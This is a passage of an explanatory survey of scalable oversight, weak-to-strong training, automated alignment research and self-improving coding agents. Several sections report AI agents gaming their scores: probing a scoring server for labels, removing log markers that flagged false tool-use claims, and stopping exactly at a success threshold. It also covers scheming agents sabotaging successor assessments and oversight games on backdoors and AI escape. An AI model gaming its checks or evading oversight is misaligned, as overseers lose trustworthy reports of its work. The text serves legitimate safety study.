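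A rater who makes random mistakes still pushes training in the right direction. Systematic mistakes are worse. If raters always prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model learns to be confidently wrong, and more ratings of the same kind reinforce this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, adds that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

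Scalable oversight refers to both this problem and the methods meant to solve it, which usually use AI to help supervisors judge work they could not judge unaided. To test such a method, researchers need tasks where somebody knows the right answer but the supervisor doesn't. In one common arrangement, called sandwiching, non-experts work with an AI system to answer questions, and experts then mark the answers.

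### Critiques and debates

The simplest help is a critique, in which a model points out flaws in a piece of work. This relies on a flaw being easier to confirm than to find. A reviewer might never notice one bad line in a thousand lines of code, but can check it quickly once a critic identifies the line and an input that makes it fail. In experiments from 2022 and 2024, model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code, though the models also reported flaws that didn't exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so it isn't clear that critics keep up as models grow.

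*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The stronger model solved programming or logic puzzles, and the weaker model judged whether each solution was right. The judge read either the solver's own defence or an exchange between the solver and a critic. With the main prompts, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on three of five pairs of models. The share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted (f in the previous section's formula) fell by 7 to 10 points.

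The critic made no difference on the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the work much less often after seeing a critique, relying on the objection instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that a critic helps when it can recognise errors the judge misses and the judge checks its objections. Rounds of rebuttal after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

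In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model defend opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. The key assumption is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. With perfect play, the debaters can narrow a long dispute to one step that the judge can check, so the judge can settle questions whose full working would be far too long to read. Real debaters do not play perfectly, and a dishonest one may build an argument so tangled that its opponent knows it is wrong but can't locate the error. Some newer versions of debate aim to prevent this.

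The evidence for debate is mixed. As *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out, most positive results come from tests in which the debaters can read a source hidden from the judge. In these tests, debate may help mainly by giving the judge quotations from that source. In earlier experiments where judges could see everything, debate had no consistent advantage over letting them answer alone.

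In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hiding a source. They asked human judges to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific development, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not rise when a single model argued for an assigned answer, an arrangement known as consultancy. The starting score was low partly because the experimenters had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken belief, but 57.6% is still modest when guessing gives 50%.

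Debate did not reliably help AI judges, which an automated training pipeline would use. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate may still be useful in training. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which training against a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another they cite, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback.

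### Dividing the judgment into parts

Some work is too large for anyone to judge, even with a critic. Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds up the supervisor in stages. Developers first train assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. People use those assistants to judge a harder task, and developers train a reward model to predict these judgments, then use it to train the next assistant. To train a system that designs computer chips, for example, developers might first train assistants that estimate a chip's heat output and look for security holes. A person who could not assess the whole design alone could combine their reports to judge it.

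Recursive reward modelling assumes that, at every level, judging a task is easier than doing it, and that errors in the lower levels do not build up. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank the method against debate for agents in practical use.

Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues also published in 2018, divides up questions. A person H splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model M answer those, and the person combines the answers. The next model then learns to produce the combined answer directly:

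$$M_{k+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, M_k)\big)$$

The new model can take on harder sub-questions in the next round. The design therefore meets the first section's tests for persistence and participation. Whether it also meets the test for gain depends on whether hard questions can be broken into parts that someone can answer and reassemble.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this holds for research. Judging whether a new model is safe, for example, involves sub-questions about how relevant a given experiment is, and experts disagree about those too. Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. It is unclear how often that is true of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

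### Learning more than the supervisor knows

The methods described so far try to improve the supervisor's judgment. Weak-to-strong training instead uses a weak supervisor's labels as they are and relies on the stronger model to learn what the supervisor meant rather than copy its mistakes. This assumes the stronger model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so training on the labels only has to elicit it.

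Burns and colleagues tested this by using small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then trained a strong model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between the weak model and that ceiling that the strong model covers:

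$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak score}}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 72% after learning from it, and the ceiling is 80%. The PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Computing the ceiling requires correct answers, so PGR can be measured only on problems that somebody can already mark.

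In 2023 experiments with models from the GPT-4 family, students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. On reward modelling (predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer), they usually recovered about 10%. This result is the most worrying because laboratories use reward models to train assistants.

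A simple change to the training objective greatly improved results on the language tasks. The added term reinforced the student's confident predictions when they conflicted with the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The term counteracts the student's tendency to copy the supervisor's errors. On reward modelling with large gaps between supervisor and student, students' accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete, as they began to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

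Human supervision of a superhuman model may be harder in two ways. A future model will have read so much human writing that it may find human mistakes easier to imitate than GPT-4 found the mistakes of a small model. GPT-4 had also seen human-level work on these tasks during pretraining, whereas a superhuman model will have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) identifies a further limit. Its bounds on the student's error imply that the weak model must itself generalise well and that its confidence must roughly match its accuracy.

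### Claude agents work on the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an experiment in which AI agents did the research on weak-to-strong training. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23.

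They then started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, a forum and code store shared with the others, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces and prescribed no procedure. Within five days and 800 cumulative agent-hours, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

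Many of the agents' ideas were simple. One method, which reached 0.68, first trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. A more elaborate method reached 0.93. It searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones, gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with the pattern, and then adjusted the student to give the same verdict regardless of the order of the two chat answers.

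The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct and stopped using the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to be judging. Some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so test-set scores influenced their search even without cheating, and 0.97 probably overstates the methods' performance somewhat.

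*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second method the researchers tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The researchers applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78, well below the best. They suspect it failed to transfer because they extracted the model's preferences too crudely. They tried only this method on the production model, so others might have worked.

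People did more than set the direction, which Anthropic described in *When AI builds itself* as their only meaningful role. They chose a problem that could be scored with one number, built datasets that resisted obvious shortcuts, supplied the baseline code, and checked for cheating. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without those starting points, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and reached almost three times the human score. With them, the agents reached more than four times that score. The human score was also easy to beat, because two people spent a week tuning known methods while the agents had 800 hours to invent new ones.

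In a broader follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 fix ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers proposed ideas, each with up to eight hours to prepare. The agents outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and starting them from a human idea made no difference. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

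All of this work aimed to improve a score, but much of alignment research has no score to improve, which is one reason Anthropic chose weak-to-strong training as the problem. If agents found a method that worked across many domains, laboratories could use it to train agents on tasks that are hard to score, such as planning a research project.

### One advance with two uses

A better critic makes a model safer to use and gives a better signal for training the next one. In the previous section's example, a filter that passed half of the wrong answers produced training data that was 33% right. A critic that passed only a quarter of them would produce data that was 50% right. If it also reviewed answers before they reached users, it would let through half as many mistakes. If the model trained on the better data is also a better critic, safety work has contributed to recursive improvement.

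A critic that spots errors well does not necessarily help a model fix them. *RefCritic* (2025) describes critics that learned to spot errors in competition mathematics more accurately than models criticising their own work. But their comments were often vague, so a model that used them to revise its answers barely improved. In *Critique-RL* (2025), by contrast, training made critics' comments more helpful, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones lagged behind. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model trains on a weak critic's comments only if they are relevant and led to a correct revision. This lets the strong model learn from a weak critic, but only on problems with known answers.

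Training a model against a critic can also make the critic less useful as a safety check, because the model may learn to get past it, as the self-judging models in the previous section did. A laboratory that wants to use critics for both training and safety therefore needs to keep some of its checks out of training.

Automating AI development could make it safer or less safe overall. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI development needs and the oversight it gets. Automated critics can narrow this gap by helping people check more work. Faster development widens it if there is more to check, or if a company could check the work but decides not to take the time.

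### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances depend on its opponent's ability. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to stop it, and gave each model a rating in each role using Elo, the system that chess players use. An overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

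$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

so an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Skill at a game generally rises with a model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The rise was not equal for the two sides. In debate, abler judges did better while abler debaters gained almost nothing. When the game was to hide malicious behaviour in a program, extra ability helped the attacker more, mainly because abler models wrote backdoors that worked. They were no better at concealing them.

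They then estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger in general ability, using the number of intermediate overseers that gave the best odds.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
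| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge in a debate would be right half the time by guessing, so even the best figure is barely above chance. Success rates generally fall further as the capability gap widens. The models are now old, and they deceived only because they were prompted to, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The more lasting conclusions are that the odds of success depend heavily on the task, and that developers should look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more.

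Intermediate overseers do not always help, because every step has to succeed. Suppose that each side's skill rises point for point with its general ability, and that the overseer has a 400-point Elo advantage over an equally able opponent. Overseeing a system 400 points more able in a single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, all four succeed 52% of the time. If the overseer has no advantage over an equally able opponent, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

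### Can each generation supervise the next?

Many researchers in this area hope that people will only have to supervise the first few systems directly. In the argument set out by Bowkis and colleagues, people confirm that the first system, Agent 0, is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Agent 0 then helps them gather evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 helps do the same for Agent 2, and so on. As long as each system is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor should be able to check it, and people can come to trust systems that no person could assess alone.

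The argument depends on Agent 0 being trustworthy. If it is scheming and the tests miss this, it can sabotage the research on Agent 1, and every later assessment will depend on that sabotaged work. Supporters can answer that people can still examine today's models, but this answer holds only as long as people can do so. In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues considered misbehaviour in current models often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways.

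The argument also requires that the steps be small and that supervision work across each one. Burns and colleagues tried this in 2023 by passing labels up through models of increasing size. The chain clearly helped on chess, helped slightly on the language tasks, and did not help with reward modelling. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 create alignment training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours the resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is the closest published test of a link in such a chain, and it is encouraging. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on a general capability index, and future steps may be larger. The early version had also already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had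 optimised against the same kind of audit that was used for the final score.

Each assessment must also be correct, and Bowkis and colleagues think assessments could be wrong even if no agent is scheming. Suppose ten research papers each double the odds that the next agent is safe. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds by 1,024. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave, they provide little more evidence than one. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce more papers than anyone can compare. In most sciences later results expose such errors, but here an error might not be exposed until a laboratory has already deployed a dangerous model.

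An agent that passes its assessment must be good at supervising as well as safe. Even an entirely honest agent could misjudge its successor, so each assessment must also establish that people will be able to check the agent's research. Assessments can also miss smaller faults, such as the hidden traits that distillation sometimes passes on.

The last requirement is that safety research keeps up with capability. Agents can try hundreds of fixes when each takes half an hour on one chip, as in the August study. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and testing a fix for one of these would take many long runs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which fixes will work, so that the long runs can be used on the most promising ones.

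Researchers can test parts of the argument before relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team plant errors in a collection of research papers while a second team, helped by AI agents, tries to find them. The organisers would know where every planted error was, so they could count how many the second team missed and see what kinds they were.

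## Agents that rewrite their own code

When a coding agent edits its own harness (its prompts, tools and control code), the change takes effect the next time the agent runs. Nobody has to train a model, so university groups and small companies can experiment with this. In a typical experiment, an agent spends days rewriting its harness, and its scores on a set of programming tasks determine which rewrites are kept.

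### The search loop

The search starts with one simple agent. In each round, a controlling program picks an existing version of the agent as the parent. The parent reads the logs of its attempts at the tasks, then proposes and codes a change to its harness, such as a better tool for editing files. The controlling program runs the resulting child on the tasks and keeps it if it qualifies.

The simplest rule is to build on the best version so far. The search then gets stuck when every available change makes that version worse, even if two changes together would help. For example, a new editing tool may lower the score until a later version's prompt explains it properly. Scores also vary from run to run, so the version with the highest score may have just been lucky.

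An archive of past versions reduces both problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps every child that still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. A version's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. For example, an agent that solves 40% of the tasks and has four children is slightly less likely to be picked than one that solves 30% and has one child. In the main run, the best agent's line of descent included two versions that scored worse than their parents and that a rule keeping only improvements would have discarded.

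### A fixed model underneath

In nearly all of these systems, the model's weights stay the same. A better harness helps the model use abilities it already has, so those abilities limit what rewriting can achieve. Zhang and colleagues ran their best harness with two models that had not been used in the search. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, o3-mini's score rose from 23.0% with the starting harness to 33.0% with the best one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. Both models used the same harness, so the 26.5-point gap between their final scores came from the models.

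A harness may also add less to stronger models. RRSI, a system from Google described below, raised Gemini 3.5 Flash from 64.6% to 78.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. A separate search with Claude Opus 4.8 raised the score from 74.2% to 80.2%. The first search eliminated 40% of the failures and the second only 23%, so starting with fewer failures doesn't fully explain the smaller gain. These results come from one benchmark, and the pattern could differ on harder tasks.

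The ceiling rises when a laboratory trains a better model, but an agent that edits only its harness does not help train it. Zhang and colleagues envision agents that also rewrite their own training scripts, but they left this for future work because of the computing required.

### STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023, applied the idea to a very small program. Their "improver" prompted a language model for better versions of a given piece of code and returned the highest-scoring one. They then ran the improver on its own source code. GPT-4 rewrote it to use more complex search methods, such as genetic algorithms, and the new version was better at improving other programs. With GPT-3.5, rewriting made the improver worse. A weak model is more likely to make bad edits, and a bad edit to the improver also makes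 every later edit worse.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applied the loop to a whole coding agent. The agent started with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing entire files. Over 80 rounds and about two weeks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the changes, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench figure comes from tasks that also guided the search, so it probably overstates the gain a little.

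The changes were ordinary engineering. Later versions viewed files by line, replaced short strings instead of whole files, and made several attempts at a task, then had a model choose among them. The best agent was about as good as the best human-built open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, similarly attribute a large share of the gains from work on harnesses in general to better engineering rather than to anything recursive.

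Zhang and colleagues also ran two controls, each with one part of the search removed. Without the archive, each version modified the latest one that still worked, and a single poor change made all later progress harder. In the second control, the original agent made every change, so the agent making the changes never improved. Its scores rose early but levelled off well before the full system's did. This result is the paper's best evidence that self-modification helped.

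The design assumes that an agent that is better at fixing bugs is also better at modifying itself, since both are coding tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a follow-up from Schmidhuber's group, casts doubt on this. An agent's own benchmark score did not reliably predict how well its descendants would do, so the follow-up chooses parents by their descendants' results.

### AIDE²: eight days without supervision

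In AIDE², the agent being improved does AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had it train models, solve optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and improve the harnesses of other agents. Every version had the same dollar budget for each task, so none could score higher just by spending more. Each version saw one set of scores while it worked, and the loop evaluated it on another set that it never saw.

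The loop ran unattended for eight days, tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The score on the hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco AI, the company behind the work, had developed by hand over two years scored 0.749. The final version divided its effort among five strategies instead of always refining its best solution. It also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made the prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the test benchmarks.

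Seven accepted rewrites look like steady progress, but some would be expected by chance. The audit of self-improvement papers by Chen and colleagues works out how many. Suppose that no rewrite is any better than the starting agent and that scores differ only through independent noise. The first rewrite has a one-in-two chance of setting a new record, the second a one-in-three chance, and so on. After N rewrites, the expected number of acceptances is

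$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

For 99 rewrites, the formula gives 4.2 acceptances. AIDE² accepted seven in its main run and four and two in two repeat runs, an average of 4.3, so the number of acceptances is weak evidence by itself. Their timing in the main run is somewhat better evidence, since four came after step 38, where the formula gives only about one.

Tests on fresh benchmarks are more convincing. Srikanth and colleagues tried four, and the final agent matched or beat the hand-built one on all of them. One was a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the search. The evolved agents found nearly the same large improvement on it in every run, while the hand-built agent found a comparable one in at most one run of three. Progress was uneven, though, since the version from step 47 beat the final version on two of the four benchmarks.

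In the main run, the hand-built agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, did all 99 rewrites. The agents it rewrote ran on Gemini 3 Flash and never took over the rewriting, so the run meets the first section's test for persistence but not its test for participation.

### RRSI and the problem of overfitting

A harness that improves on the tasks used in the search may do no better on other tasks. In *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), an unrestricted search on legal tasks raised the score on those tasks from 89.4 to 92.8, but the average on three unseen benchmarks of office and professional work rose only from 39.7 to 40.3. Two of the four earlier methods tested in the paper produced harnesses that scored lower on the unseen benchmarks than the starting harness.

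RRSI, short for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, restricts the search in several ways. The number of edits allowed in one proposal shrinks as the search goes on, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped. A critic model reads each proposal and rejects any that contains task names or answers. Before the search starts, repeated runs of the unchanged harness show how much scores vary by chance, and a new version may not fall below the best score so far by more than that amount. A version with a clear gain must also justify its running cost:

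$$\Delta C \le \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta S$$

Here ΔS is the gain in score, ΔC is the proportional increase in tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and the two constants set how large an increase in tokens a given gain can justify. Components that stop contributing become candidates for deletion.

With these restrictions, the score on the legal tasks rose only to 90.5, but the average on the unseen benchmarks reached 43.6. Some of that gain came from extra computation. The RRSI harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the starting harness and 3.80 million for the final harness from the unrestricted search.

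Other evidence on transfer is mixed. *ModularRSI* (2026) reports that a harness developed on terminal tasks also improved bug fixing, and vice versa. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing methods on tasks increasingly different from those used in the search and found inconsistent gains.

### ELITE: improving without a benchmark

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed the benchmark from the search and measured task performance only after the search ended. Their system, ELITE, proposes seven changes in each round and builds each one separately from the same parent. The model then reads the seven programs, works out which changes are compatible, and writes a single child that combines them. The child replaces its parent if it compiles and passes basic checks of its tool calls and control flow.

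They also reran the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine from the same starting agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The figures are averages over three searches.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search time | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
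| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

The two older systems had used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, so their scores on those tasks are probably inflated. On the other two benchmarks, they gained almost nothing. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine paper, by contrast, the agent developed on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot. One possible explanation is that the weaker model of 2024 needed help with basic file editing, which is useful on any coding benchmark. With a newer model, more of the remaining gain may be specific to the tasks used in the search.

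ELITE's advantage was less clear with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. ELITE reached 45.6% on SWE-bench Pro, behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0%, but did better on the other two benchmarks. When Ren and colleagues removed the basic checks, the agent ended no better than it began.

Tests of each version after one of the DeepSeek searches had finished showed that most of the gain came from the first accepted update, which raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more updates raised it only to 86.7%, with two declines along the way. The gains were spread more evenly when ELITE started from an established agent running Claude Opus 5.5. That agent scored 71.7% at the start, 73.3% after one accepted update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six.

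### Testing the improver

Better scores on coding tasks do not establish that an agent has become better at improving agents. That takes the comparison described earlier, in which an early and a late version get the same starting system and the same budget. If g(s, I) is the average gain that improver I achieves from starting point s, the test is whether

$$g(s, I_{\text{later}}) > g(s, I_{\text{earlier}})$$

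If the two gains are equal, the system is an ordinary optimiser that happens to be working on its own code.

The record of a single run is not enough to determine whether the improver is getting better, because the agent it works on changes too. Chen and colleagues give an example with two starting agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an earlier improver works on A and a later one on B, the later gain is eight times as large even though the improvers are equally good. Gains can also shrink near a ceiling while the improver gets better.

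The Darwin Gödel Machine's control run, in which the original agent made every change, has a similar limitation. After the first round, the control run and the main run were working on different agents. The comparison shows that letting the improver change helped over 80 rounds, but not that a later version would beat an earlier one if both started with the same agent. Seven of the 26 papers in the audit that claimed a better improver relied on this kind of comparison.

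STOP, MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS ran the full test with a matched budget. AIDE² did too, but it did not claim to have produced a better improver.

| System | Improvers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | Original and rewritten, on the same tasks and starting code | Rewritten one better with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| MetaRSI | Original and updated, on two copies of one system | Gains of 4.9 and 7.2 points |
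| Sivia | Initial and learned, on the same written skill | Learned one better |
| MASS | First and second generation of a model, on the same tasks | Second generation better |
| AIDE² | Hand-built agent and the agent from step 47, three runs each | Final scores of 0.782 and 0.780, inconclusive |

MetaRSI's result is the clearest because its final scores came from protected test data kept separate from the search. MASS is less convincing because one model acted as agent, evaluator and optimiser. It also showed gains when graded by judge models, but its results stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

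In the AIDE² test, the evolved agent came close to its final score in about 20 steps, while the hand-built one took about 40. This would be a recursive gain if it held up, but three runs per agent are too few to tell. Those six runs already took three times as many steps as the original search, and Srikanth and colleagues considered a decisive test too expensive to run.

Three more papers started both improvers from the same point but did not state that the budgets were equal. Two of these compared improvers from several successive rounds, which is closer to a test of compounding. The later improvers did better, but that may be because they used more computing.

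The audit also has weaknesses. An AI assistant made the first classification of every paper. On a sample of 30 papers, it disagreed with a human coder in 177 cases, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of them. Among the papers in that sample that called their own systems recursive self-improvement, 45% had tested the final system on tasks not used for selection, so the 60% reported for the whole collection is probably too high. The count of four is more reliable because an independent coder reviewed every comparison of improvers.

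### The cost of checking

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured the overhead of self-improvement for an agent in use. They gave agents a sequence of repository and terminal tasks, scored each task before the agent could learn from it, and counted all the tokens spent on improvement as a tax. For comparison, they included an agent that never changed and one that kept a note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the second agent reviewed its recent failures and revised the note without testing the revision.

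The table gives average accuracy and total tokens across the four combinations of two models and two sets of tasks. EvoSkill searches for reusable instructions, while Meta-Harness and RRSI change the harness.

| Method | Accuracy | Total tokens | Share of the tax spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 54.5% | 0.93 billion | |
| One page of notes | 59.2% | 0.95 billion | none |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 billion | 74.8% |
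| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 billion | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2.73 billion | 93.6% |

Checking candidates uses many tokens because each one has to attempt whole tasks, often alongside several older versions. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens retesting versions it already had and 182 million on the 89 tasks it was meant to solve. Much of the remaining overhead (tokens not used to solve the tasks) also produced nothing that the agents later used. For Meta-Harness, 53% of the overhead went to candidates that never ran on a later task.

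Some of the differences in accuracy are tiny. With DeepSeek on the terminal tasks, the agent with notes solved just one more of the 89 tasks than Meta-Harness did. The setting also favours methods that use few tokens to find improvements. RRSI and EvoSkill normally search once on a fixed set of tasks and then stay unchanged, and a short sequence leaves few tasks over which an improvement can recover the tokens used to find it. In the same DeepSeek test, Meta-Harness used about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the agent with notes, but its tax was 578 million tokens. If it had then stopped searching and kept the same saving, it would have broken even after about 1,700 tasks. A company whose agent handles thousands of tasks a day could reach that point quickly, but someone working on a single project might never reach it.

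The note-taking agent still matched or exceeded the accuracy of the more elaborate Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI in all four settings, using about a third as many tokens. Only its note is recursive, since the procedure for revising the note never changes.

### Agents that game their own tests

These agents can also reward-hack. In a side experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims.

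A test can also be wrong without anyone tampering with it. The audit describes a robotics system that accepted a new skill only after it passed several checks, including trials on new scenes. One check counted an object as reached if the robot was within a certain distance of it, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance. After 123 rounds of accepted changes, the robot had never completed its target task.

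AIDE² is a more encouraging case. Srikanth and colleagues had its agents speed up kernels for graphics chips, then measured how much of each speed-up remained when the kernel ran inside a real training program. The starting agent gamed the speed test in 55% of 38 cases, and the final agent in 32%. The hand-built agent gamed it in 39%, only about three cases more than the final agent. The search did not directly reward honest behaviour, although judging agents on hidden data may have discouraged solutions that only looked good.

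The final AIDE² agent also repaired a fault in its own evaluation. One task's scoring script failed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent added code to prevent this. The repair was legitimate, but it could account for part of the agent's higher score on the tasks used in the search. The access that allowed this repair would also have let the agent make the test easier.

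## AI that speeds up the training of AI

AI systems can also rewrite the software that trains models. Much of this software is easy to score because a program can time the code and check that its output is still correct. Parts of chip design can be scored similarly. By 2025, a Google AI system that searched for such improvements had found one that sped up the training of the Gemini models that the system itself ran on.

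### How AlphaEvolve searches

To use Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an engineer supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs each candidate program and returns one or more scores (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The starting code can be crude as long as it runs.

In each round, a controlling program takes a parent from a database of earlier programs and puts it in a prompt with some other past programs and their scores. A Gemini model replies with edits, giving the exact lines to replace and the new lines. The controlling program applies the edits, runs the child through the evaluation function, and stores it with its scores. Like the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the database favours high scorers but keeps a variety of designs.

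The 2025 version used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, produced many candidates, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ideas. Evaluating one candidate could take around 100 hours of computing, so the system ran easy tests first and ran harder ones only on candidates that did well.

Novikov and colleagues also tested versions of AlphaEvolve with parts removed. On a matrix multiplication problem, the search did worse when every round started from the original program, and also when only the small model wrote the edits. A better Gemini should therefore improve AlphaEvolve too.

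### What it changed at Google

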